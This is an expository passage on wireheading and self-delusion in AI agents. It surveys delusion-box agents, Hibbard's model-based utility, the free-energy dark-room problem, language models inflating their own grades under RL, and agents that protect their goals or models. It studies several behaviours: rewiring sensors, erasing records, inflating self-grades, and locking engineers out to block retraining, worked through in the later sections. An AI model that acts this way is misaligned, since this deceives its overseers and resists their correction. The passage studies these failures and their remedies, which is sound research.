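If r is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, at which both options are worth 2/3. This threshold is an upper limit. If a world without a box also yielded only 0.5 on average, the agent would try the box as soon as its credence passed 1/2.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers pleasant illusions to anyone willing to give up the real world. A reward-seeking agent would enter the machine, but an agent of the kind Hibbard proposed, which computes its utility from its model of the world, would not.

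However, the reward-seeker has no reason to block evidence. It can replace the reward and leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it can keep learning about the world.

### An agent that wants to predict

The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it is watching a lamp that flashes red or green once per step, repeating a fixed sequence of three flashes. The agent considers all eight possible sequences equally likely, so each of the first three flashes rules out half of the remaining sequences. A delusion box covers the agent's camera, and the agent knows how to use the box.

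If the agent watches the lamp, it can expect to predict half of the first three flashes correctly, and every flash after that. If it programs the box to show green every time, all its predictions will be correct from the start.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* has utility −ρ(h), so it gains only by ruling out environments. It cares only about how much it will know at one future step. The table shows how both agents would do after different numbers of flashes.

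| Flashes | Environments left after watching | Expected correct predictions: watching | Expected correct predictions: box | Knowledge-seeker's utility: watching | Knowledge-seeker's utility: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1/4 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | −1/8 | −1 |

The box saves the prediction-seeker only 1.5 errors on average, because this world is so simple. In a world that took 1,000 such flashes to identify, the box would save about 500. Ring and Orseau argue more generally that each wrong prediction rules out possibilities that held at least half of the agent's remaining credence, so the number of errors needed to learn an environment depends on how improbable it seemed at first. Learning that the environment contains a box takes fewer errors than learning everything about it. Once the agent gives more than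 half of its credence to environments with a box, it will program a predictable sequence and stop receiving observations from the inner environment.

Boris had to forget that he had forged the coastguard's letter before he could benefit from it, but the prediction-seeker can remember what it has done and isn't deceived by the box. It correctly predicts that it will see green, and it still has credence 1/2 that the lamp behind the box is red, as its evidence warrants. Distinguishing the belief it holds from the belief its evidence warrants therefore doesn't remove its motive to use the box. Like Emily in the garden of imps, it has made its beliefs more accurate by changing the facts they are about.

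### An agent that wants to know

The two agents rank observations in opposite orders. Suppose the chance of seeing green is p. The prediction-seeker's expected score is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The knowledge-seeker's ρ(h) will be multiplied by p if it sees green and by 1 − p if it sees red, so its expected utility is −ρ(h) × (p² + (1 − p)²). If it starts from −1, the results are:

| Chance of green | Prediction-seeker's expected score | Knowledge-seeker's expected utility |
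|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

The knowledge-seeker gains from any observation it can't predict with certainty, and gains most from those that are hardest to predict. Rewards are comparatively easy to fake, but a fake sequence of observations is worth nothing to the knowledge-seeker because it wrote the program that generates the sequence and can predict the output. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that an agent can't put new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would be putting there.

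Ring and Orseau claim only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently. If it were unsure whether the box worked, it could learn something by trying it once.

The argument also assumes that the agent's history is accurate. If the agent could delete the entry showing that it had programmed the box, a fake sequence of colours would look like new information, and the altered history would have a lower ρ(h). In the interview, Orseau mentions other work with Ring on environments that can rewrite an agent's memory, and says that such changes seem hard for the agent to detect.

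### What Ring and Orseau establish

Ring and Orseau present their conclusions as seven "statements" supported by "arguments", which are mostly less rigorous than theorems and proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeker and the box concerns an ideal version of the agent that already knows the true environment but still gets its utility from ρ(h). They expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau (2011) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that the learning agent does as well as possible in the long run, for certain ways of weighting future steps.

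Ring and Orseau then drop the assumption that nothing can damage the agent. They place its code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. They also introduce a *survival agent* that cares only about keeping its original code. In a simplified case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that repeats one useless action. The ideal reward-seeker then behaves exactly like the survival agent, because it can get the full reward as long as it can still program the box.

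The prediction-seeker also wants to survive, but it has blinded itself to threats. This gives it a reason to seek some evidence from outside, which would help it avoid danger but lead to some wrong predictions. Suppose each look means half a correct prediction fewer on average, and losing its code would mean 1,000 fewer. It should look whenever this would lower the chance of losing its code by more than 1 in 2,000.

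The knowledge-seeker protects its code too, because it can't direct its own learning if the environment replaces that code. It also has to do more than survive, since an agent safely watching an unchanging light learns nothing. But Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it more timid, so it may pass up evidence that is dangerous to collect.

### Staring at a detuned television

The 2011 knowledge-seeker works only in environments without randomness. If the environment can be random, ρ(h) becomes the probability that the agent's prior gave to everything it has observed. That probability falls whenever something improbable happens, even if the agent learns nothing from it.

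Suppose a television next to the lamp shows one of 100 equally likely patterns at random. One look at the television would raise the agent's utility from −1 to −0.01, whereas one look at the lamp would raise it only to −0.5. The agent would watch the television forever, so it would never find out which of the eight sequences the lamp is following. Orseau told MIRI that one could call this a form of self-delusion. The agent doesn't need a delusion box for it, because the television's noise is real.

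Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the agent by giving it utility for *information gain*, the fall in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. They measured uncertainty by entropy. Eight equally likely environments have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions would identify the true one. Each of the lamp's first three flashes gives the agent 1 bit of information, and the television gives it 0. They showed that this agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences of even the actions it doesn't take.

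*Information gain* is a utility over beliefs, so the curvature rule applies to it. Entropy is a concave function of the agent's credences, which makes the agent's utility convex. The agent therefore can never expect to lose by looking at evidence, and has no reason to avoid it. A surprising observation can still increase its uncertainty. For example, if its credences in two environments move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, but the agent can't foresee such a loss.

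The formal definition calculates utility from the credences that Bayes' rule assigns given the agent's history, so a pill like Boris's is worth nothing to the agent. If utility depended instead on the beliefs it held, the agent would want such a pill. A pill that made it certain of one of the eight sequences, chosen at random, would be worth the full 3 bits, even though that sequence would be wrong seven times out of eight.

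In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared these agents in simulated mazes where one tile gave out rewards at random. In one set of trials, the agents knew the layout and were unsure only where that tile was. Once they had found it, its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. Agents that sought improbable observations, called entropy-seekers, stayed on the tile, although there was nothing left to learn. The information-seeking agent wandered at random, because every action now had a value of 0 for it.

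When the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-seeking agent explored far more of the maze than the others. In one run it found the reward tile early, ignored the reward and kept exploring, and had discovered over 90% of the maze after 440 steps. The two sets of trials differed in what the agents were uncertain about at the start. An agent rewarded only for reducing its uncertainty has no incentive to check anything its prior treats as settled, even if the prior is wrong.

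Entropy-seekers can go wrong even without a random television. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example in which the environment might stop producing observations. One action would tell the agent which of two environments it is in, but has only a 0.1 chance of producing an observation. Another has a 0.5 chance of producing an observation, which would be the same in both environments. The entropy formula gives the informative action a value of 0.43 and the uninformative one 0.5, so the agent takes the uninformative action and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to ignore the cases where the environment stops changes the values to 1 and 0, and the agent then takes the informative action.

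### Why don't animals sit in dark rooms?

The free-energy principle, a theory about living things developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has a similar problem. According to the principle, organisms act to minimise free energy, which is an upper limit on their surprise. Surprise here means how improbable an organism's sensations are under its own model of the world. Critics object that an animal with this aim should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, much as the prediction-seeker stays in front of an endless green light.

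Thornton, Friston and Clark debate the objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that a dark room has little variety but may still be very surprising. The variety of an animal's sensations, H(s), depends only on the sensations, while its average surprise, H(s | m), also depends on its model, m.

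Suppose a mouse's model splits nearly all its probability equally among 16 kinds of meadow scene, and gives an hour of total darkness a chance of 1 in 1,000. Surprise in bits is the number of times you halve 1 to reach the probability. An hour in the meadow therefore carries about 4 bits of surprise and an hour in a dark room about 10, so a mouse that minimizes surprise should leave the room. A cave animal that gives darkness a chance of 0.9 would be surprised by only 0.15 bits and should stay. Friston points out that such animals exist.

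This reply works only if the mouse keeps expecting meadows. If it learned freely from experience, it would come to expect darkness after a long stay in the dark, and it would lose its reason to leave. Friston allows for learning, but he also says that evolution supplies some expectations in advance. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the example of an innate aversion to dehydration. If that aversion is an expectation of being well hydrated, the animal needs to keep it even when thirsty. The expectation then works like Anscombe's shopping list, because the animal changes the world to fit it. So an agent that minimises surprise may avoid the dark room because some of its expectations resist revision.

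The reply doesn't deal with the delusion box either. A mouse that could program its own senses could sit in the dark and show itself the meadow it expects. Like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, it would have a reason to stop only if this endangered its survival.

Thornton, the information theorist, objects instead that appealing to a model makes the theory fit almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots that minimise surprise at a football match, each with its own way of assigning probabilities. All four see a blob of pink pixels. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, and another does nothing because its model expects blobs. The third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution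 selects for it. Clark, the philosopher, doubts this because many different animals live successfully in the same wood.

In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues gave another answer to the dark room objection, which Sun and Firestone had revived. They argue that an agent that minimises surprise over the long term will explore now to make better predictions later. The quantity it minimises, expected free energy, includes a term that rewards expected information gain. Sun and Firestone had objected that people ride rollercoasters and read poetry without any such long-term benefit, and Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain these activities in detail.

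Looking further ahead would not get an agent out of every dark room. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker also counts its future predictions, but it still uses the box because a sequence it programmed itself will never surprise it. To make such an agent look outside, the information-gain term would have to outweigh the prediction errors that looking would cause, and a term that strong would make the agent partly a knowledge-seeker.

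### Choosing the question

The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker both care about their epistemic state, but only the prediction-seeker shuts evidence out. It does so because it is scored on predicting whatever reaches its camera, and it can make that input easier to predict. The shape of its utility function isn't the reason. On a fixed question, its expected score is a convex function of its credence, so it wouldn't expect evidence to lower its score. If it were scored on predicting the lamp's true colours, it would watch the lamp, because the early flashes would help it predict the later ones. The knowledge-seeker has to find out which of eight environments it is in, and nothing it does to its camera will make that easier.

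## An agent whose utility is computed from its learned model of the world

Designers could make an agent's utility depend on what it thinks is happening in the world rather than on what reaches its camera. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed this as a way to prevent self-delusion, in which an agent uses a delusion box or similar trick to raise its own utility.

Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged from his mental model of the house that they were reasonably happy. Films don't affect this kind of judgement because Hibbard knows they are make-believe, so watching one changes his model of a fictional world but not his model of the real one.

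### From history to model to utility

An agent of this kind calculates its utility in two steps. It first infers a model from its history h. It considers many programs that might be producing its observations, and picks the program q for which

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

is highest. Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h in response to the agent's actions, and ρ(q) is the agent's prior credence in q, which is higher for shorter programs.

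The second step deals with what the agent can't see. The program q has internal states, such as the position of each dog, and many different sequences of these states may fit the same history. If z is one such sequence, the utility of the history is

u(h) = the sum, over all z, of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where P(z | h, q) is the probability of z according to the model, and u_q(h, z) is the utility if z is what really happened. Suppose Hibbard's model gives probability 0.9 to the dogs resting in the kitchen, which is worth 1, and 0.1 to their being stuck outside in the rain, which is worth 0.2. His utility is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

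This is a utility over beliefs, but it is linear in the model's probabilities. So as long as q stays the same and u_q does not depend on the observations themselves, the agent ranks its options just as an agent with utility over states would, and Good's theorem applies to it.

### Why a fake reading is worth nothing

Suppose an agent cares about a lamp in a locked room, and its utility is the warranted credence that the lamp is on. A sensor in the room reports "on" or "off" without error. The agent's credence starts at 0.1. It can try to turn the lamp on by remote control, which leaves it on with probability 0.8, or it can rewire the sensor to report "on" whether or not the lamp is on.

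If the agent tries to light the lamp, the sensor will read "on" with probability 0.8, which warrants a credence of 1 that the lamp is lit, and "off" with probability 0.2, which warrants a credence of 0. The attempt has an expected utility of 0.8.

If it rewires the sensor, it is certain to see "on". By Bayes' rule, its credence should then be

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

If the agent rewires the sensor, it remembers doing so, and the reading carries no information about the lamp. Its credence that the lamp is lit stays where it began, so the agent tries to light the lamp instead. An agent with utility over observations would rewire the sensor, because that guarantees an "on" reading, which is worth 1 to it, while an honest attempt to light the lamp is worth only 0.8.

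The fake fails because the agent's history includes its actions, and so includes the rewiring, a point Hibbard stresses. If the utility function ignored actions, the agent couldn't account for having blocked its own view.

So far the agent has no reason to rewire the sensor or to protect it, because trying to light the lamp gives an expected utility of 0.8 whether or not it also rewires the sensor. The sensor becomes valuable once the agent can act on its readings. Suppose there is time for a second attempt, which would again leave the lamp on with probability 0.8, even if it was already on. With a working sensor, the agent will try again only if it sees "off", and the lamp will end up on with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. With a rewired sensor, the probability stays at 0.8 whether or not the agent tries again, so the working sensor adds 0.16 to expected utility.

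### Guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard's own examples depend on honest readings being useful. In one, the environment contains a hidden true-or-false variable that takes a random value every four steps and keeps it until the next draw. The agent sees the variable through a channel that it can override with any value, which gives it a simple delusion box. At each step it guesses the variable's next value and gets a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

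If the agent leaves the channel alone, it can guess correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overrides the channel permanently, it can only guess at random, for an average of 0.5. It therefore leaves the channel alone.

During a training period, the agent has to discover by experiment that something lies behind the channel. If it overrides the channel for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something other than the channel must have stored it. The agent's model therefore needs a separate hidden variable, and the utility function uses that variable.

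Unlike Hibbard's agent, which tries to guess the state of the world behind the channel, the prediction-seeker tries to guess what the channel will show, so it would override the same channel and score 1 at every step.

Hibbard concludes from his examples that such an agent must sharpen its estimates of the hidden state to maximise utility, so it has to keep observing. This is too broad, because the lamp agent with only one attempt gains nothing from a sharper estimate. It doesn't fake its reading because a fake reading is worthless to it. Hibbard himself mentions another exception, a world without randomness, where an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything and would place no extra value on further observations. He also acknowledges that he argues from examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion.

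Everitt and Hutter later gave a short proof for a simplified setting. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the lamp, and a delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the delusion drops out of the formula for expected utility, so the agent has no incentive to create one. If a delusion can change a state's utility by at most some small amount, it can change expected utility by no more than that. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about utility. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions were different in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument covers both.

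### Would the agent change what it wants?

Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, even an agent that could rewrite its own code won't adopt a utility function that fake readings satisfy. The agent judges every possible future version of itself by its present utility function. If the lamp agent rewrote itself to care about the sensor's reading, the new version would rewire the sensor. The present function assigns that outcome a utility of only 0.1, so the agent doesn't make the change.

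The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent would get more utility, by its present standards, from switching to some new policy than from keeping its current one. Then the new policy must do better after at least one possible next observation. But at every point the current policy already picks the action and successor policy with the highest value by those standards, so no other policy can do better after that observation.

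Hibbard assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and rewrites itself only when the change is a strict improvement. He also assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's code, which is doubtful for a real computer because its hardware is part of the environment. The result isn't specific to model-based utility functions. A reward-seeking agent that planned to use a delusion box would also keep its utility function, so the result applies to bad designs as well as good ones.

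In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this to his own reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He foresees that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, and he values them now.

Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its way of predicting, despite what the proof may seem to imply. The agent can't judge a better model by looking forward with its existing one, so it has to learn by looking back over its history. It does this because its designers built it to, not because it chooses to. If it could choose, it might want to keep its present model, because its goal depends on that model.

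### What the cure needs

Hibbard's agent avoids the delusion box only if its model represents the box as a box. Suppose the lamp agent discovers that a certain command makes the sensor report "on". The command might light the lamp, or it might affect only the sensor. If the agent has credence c in the first explanation, its credence that the lamp is on after the command should be

c + (1 − c) × 0.1

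This exceeds 0.8, the value of an ordinary attempt, once c is above about 0.78. If the agent is wrong, it will then delude itself by accident. Under Hibbard's procedure the agent is less cautious, because the first step keeps only the most probable program. With only these two explanations available, the agent would treat the command as certain to light the lamp once c passed 0.5.

Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters anyway. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply doesn't help much in the lamp case, because the agent would go on seeing "on", just as it expected, and nothing would reveal its mistake.

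Whether an agent's model tracks the lamp or only the sensor can depend on how the agent learned the model. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent something only if some possible future observation would reveal it. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent can remove the pictures it has taped to its camera lens, so the model has to track the real diamonds to predict what the agent will see afterward. If the pictures could never come off, accurate prediction would not require this.

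The agent also has to match its utility function to the right part of its learned model. Designers write the function before the agent has learned anything, so they can only describe what the agent should look for. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If it finds no match, it may fail, or it may keep exploring to look for one.

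A wrong match could be worse than no match. In the guessing example, the designers describe the target as "the environment variable that is observed". If the agent took this to mean the output of the channel, it could override the channel to agree with its guesses and score 1 every time, compared with 0.875 for honest guessing. Everitt and Hutter describe a utility function that has this flaw by design, because its value is the reward that the sensors show after any tampering. It counts as a utility over states because the sensors are part of the world, but an agent with this utility would fake its sensor readings.

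### If utility depends on the belief held

The cure also fails if the agent can gain by rewriting its own model or history. In Hibbard's mathematical setting, the history is a permanent record and the agent calculates its probabilities from it by fixed rules, so the belief held is always the belief warranted. A real machine stores both its history and its model in memory, where the agent might be able to edit them. Whether it would want to depends on which belief its utility function uses. The table gives the lamp agent's expected utility under three versions of the function:

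| What the agent does | Sensor reading | Belief warranted | Belief held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to light the lamp | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewires the sensor | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rewires the sensor and erases the record of doing so | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Edits its model to be certain that the lamp is on | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent that values having a warranted belief that the lamp is lit will try to light it, but an agent that values holding that belief, warranted or not, will deceive itself instead, for the same reason that Boris would take the pill.

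Designers could get different agents from Hibbard's formula, because P(z | h, q) could mean either the belief that today's model warrants or the number that the agent's program will produce when it runs the calculation tomorrow. If designers feed the program's output into a scoring function at each step, and the agent plans to maximize its future scores, they have built an agent that values the belief held.

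### Language models that grade themselves

All these agents plan ahead, but a system's judgement can also become distorted without any planning. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. If the reward depends on the system's own judgement, training can make that judgement more favourable.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The outside score for the summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

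Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In the Control condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade was the reward, so the model could always get the maximum by giving itself full marks. If honest work gets it 0.2, inflating its grade gains it 0.8 per round.

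When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stood at about 0.05. In the Control condition, the outside score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

| Task | Inflation in the Selfgrade condition | Inflation in the Honest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
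| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

More than half of the inflation on summaries therefore appeared even when the grade didn't affect the reward. Using the grade as the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation, though some of that may reflect worse summaries rather than higher grades. Models that inflated their grades didn't always give up on the task. Mistral overrated itself but still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

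Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks. The way they measured inflation could also produce this pattern. No grade can exceed 1, so a model that judges 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20. A fair grade for a good summary would count as inflated if the summary shared few words with the reference. The comparison between the Honest and Selfgrade conditions is better evidence, because the two differ only in whether the grade sets the reward.

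Cutting the link between grade and reward removed much of the inflation. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people trust or deploy them.

### Is a grade a belief?

Africa and Ting recorded only the grades that the models wrote, which may differ from what the models believed. A model could learn to write "1" after every answer while its internal estimate of its accuracy stayed the same, much as an agent might store one credence for computing its utility and another for choosing its actions.

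Models' reports can differ greatly from their internal estimates. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models how confident they were in their answers. On multiple-choice tasks, the researchers compared these reports with the probability that each model internally gave to its chosen answer. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the internal probabilities are also an imperfect measure of belief. The self-grading experiment therefore shows that training changed what the models reported, but not whether it changed what they believed.

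Other training methods reward something closer to a belief. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied methods that reward a language model for being certain or for agreeing with itself. In one of them, the model answers the same question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. If training fully adapted the model to one round of these rewards, the odds of the most common answer would change as follows:

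new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the weight on a penalty for changing the model. This has the same form as the rule that raised Boris's credence from 0.33 to 0.91 on worthless evidence. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, the model will end up giving that answer every time, whether or not it is right.

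He and colleagues tested these methods on a small model learning mathematics. Rewarding agreement worked about as well as rewarding correct answers at first, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The most stable settings only delayed this collapse to about 1,000 training steps. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding certainty. On 22 of them, the model became more confident, but its preferred answer did not switch between right and wrong.

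*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to wrong answers that win the vote. Performance stabilised when the researchers removed these from training, but they needed the correct answers to know which to remove. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid the problem without correct answers by using the model's certainty selectively. It reports better results than earlier methods of this kind.

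None of these models tries to avoid evidence, but reinforcement learning can reward only answers that a model still produces. As training makes one answer more likely, the model produces the others less often, so a confident mistake becomes harder to correct. Hibbard's solution doesn't prevent this, because it affects only how an agent evaluates its plans. If training had already altered an agent's model to give the answers that earned a reward, the agent would go wrong even if it valued only the belief its present model warrants.

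## An agent that protects its predictive model to keep its goal fixed

Hibbard proposed computing an agent's utility from a learned model. This guards against self-delusion but also ties the agent's goal to that model. If engineers install a better model, the same utility function may start to reward something else. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to refuse the better model, even if it expects the new one to predict more accurately. This reasoning extends an older argument about why agents protect their goals.

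### Why agents guard what they want

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, including protecting their own utility functions, unless their designers counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books and an arsonist who tries to give it the goal of burning them. If the arsonist succeeds, the agent's later self will work against everything the agent now wants, so the agent should resist.

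According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot would also resist a change that made it want to play checkers, because it would then play less chess. Suppose the robot has time for ten games a day, and after the change five of them would be checkers. The changed robot would be satisfied with that, but the robot makes the decision before the change, when it values only chess, and by that standard the change halves what it achieves.

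Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new. Its beliefs would normally be just as open to revision, because they are tools for reaching the goal. Bostrom also expects many agents to seek better reasoning and more information, since these help with almost any goal.

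Both writers describe exceptions. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might give itself a visible taste for revenge to deter attacks. An agent might also delete a part of its utility function that it never expects to use, if storing it takes a lot of resources. Bostrom adds the case of an agent that wants to become more compassionate. In all these cases, the agent still judges the change by its current goal.

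### Judging a change to oneself

The argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how its later self will act. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens when one of these assumptions fails. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use from the next step on.

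The agent values an action at the expected utility of the next step plus γ times the value of everything after it. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later utility counts for less. Everitt, Filan and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

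Suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of winning each game if it tries. If it sends the command during one game, it will lose every later game, because it will no longer care which moves it makes. With one game per step and γ = 0.9, the weights on all its games add up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it assumes it will follow | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite |
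|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have later | Present or later | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Later | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it calculates as if it would keep playing as before, so it might rewrite or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it would give up nearly all its future wins.

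Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will switch only to policies that do equally well by its original utility function. If a new policy would choose a worse action after some observation, its expected value is lower, because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it. This proof covers every optimal agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily, whereas Hibbard had shown only that some optimal agent does not modify itself.

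The proof doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. It also assumes that self-modification leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, so it can't directly show whether an agent would protect them.

It does reveal an indirect threat to learning. Designers often make a system try random actions some of the time, so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Suppose the chess agent has to play a random opening in one game out of ten, and expects a 0.2 chance of winning those games instead of 0.6. By its own estimate, the random openings lower its average by 0.04 wins per game, so a realistic agent may stop playing them. A Bayesian agent already explores as much as is optimal under its own model, so it expects any more exploration to be wasteful, even though the designers added it in case that model was wrong.

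### When the goal is written in the model's terms

Everitt and colleagues extended the argument to beliefs in their work on reward tampering. Their agent has a predictive model that compresses its history into a *belief state*, B. B could be a list of credences about hidden parts of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. The agent's reward, R(B), is a function of this belief state.

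Suppose the lamp agent's belief state is a list of numbers, the third of which is its credence that the lamp is on, and R returns the third number. Engineers then install a better model that also tracks the wiring and the heating, and in this model the third number is the credence that the heating is on. R is unchanged, but the new model has changed the agent's goal, so the agent will now heat the room and leave the lamp off.

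Now let the agent choose whether to allow the engineers in or lock them out. Everitt and colleagues draw a causal diagram of such a situation, in which this path runs from the agent's choice to its reward:

first action → model at step 2 → second action → belief state at step 3, according to the present model → reward

The first action determines whether the agent has the old model or the new one at step 2. That model determines whether the agent then tries to light the lamp or heat the room. Its action affects the room and the sensor reading, and therefore the belief state that the *present* model would assign at step 3. R scores that belief state. If the new model would lead to a dark room, the agent expects a low score and has a reason to lock the engineers out.

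Everitt and colleagues conclude in their Claim 12 that an agent that foresees its successor's choices may have a motive to preserve its predictive model. They write "may" because an arrow in such a diagram marks only a possible influence. The diagram can therefore rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists. For example, if the third number meant "lamp" in both models, the agent would have no reason of this kind to refuse.

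The agent uses its present model to judge what later events would show, so the reward at the end of the path depends on the belief warranted. Valuing the warranted belief removed Boris's motive to take the pill, but it gives the lamp agent a motive to resist retraining, since a successor with a different model would no longer aim at what the present model warrants. Valuing the belief held would not solve the problem, because the agent would then resemble the hedonistic chess player and look for a model whose third number was always 1.

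### Learning without changing the model

An agent that protects its model can still update its credences as that model prescribes, and may even spend resources on a better sensor. It protects the hypotheses it can consider, the prior credence it gives each one, the rule that turns observations into belief states, and the layout of those states that R relies on.

The line between learning and self-modification depends partly on how designers describe the agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that a standard learning algorithm responds differently to a situation as it gains experience, but their framework doesn't count this as self-modification. The algorithm follows a single rule from histories to actions, and that rule already includes the learning. An agent with a sufficiently broad model, such as AIXI, can do all its learning this way. The motive to protect the predictive model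 matters for an agent with a narrower model, which may encounter something it can't represent.

The distinction between beliefs and models can have an awkward result for neural networks. Some networks have an internal state that changes with every observation while their weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Everitt and colleagues count a change in the internal state as a new belief, and a change in the weights through further training as a new model. An agent built on such a network could therefore update its beliefs with every observation and still resist being trained on those observations later.

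### Planning as if the model will stay the same

The agent's predictive model affects its reward through its successor's choice, so designers can remove the motive to protect the model by leaving that step out of the agent's calculation. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *TI-considering* if it accounts for the possibility that its later self will choose differently. TI stands for time-inconsistency, the conflict between an agent's present plans and its later choices. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions. Claim 13 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no motive to preserve or change its future model.

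Suppose the lamp agent has a 0.7 chance of lighting the lamp with its present model. It thinks retraining would lower this to 0.63, because R might misread the new model. Locking the engineers out costs 0.01. The two kinds of agent would compare their options as follows:

| Agent | Expected success if it allows retraining | Expected success if it blocks retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 0.63 | 0.69 |
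| TI-ignoring | 0.70 | 0.69 |

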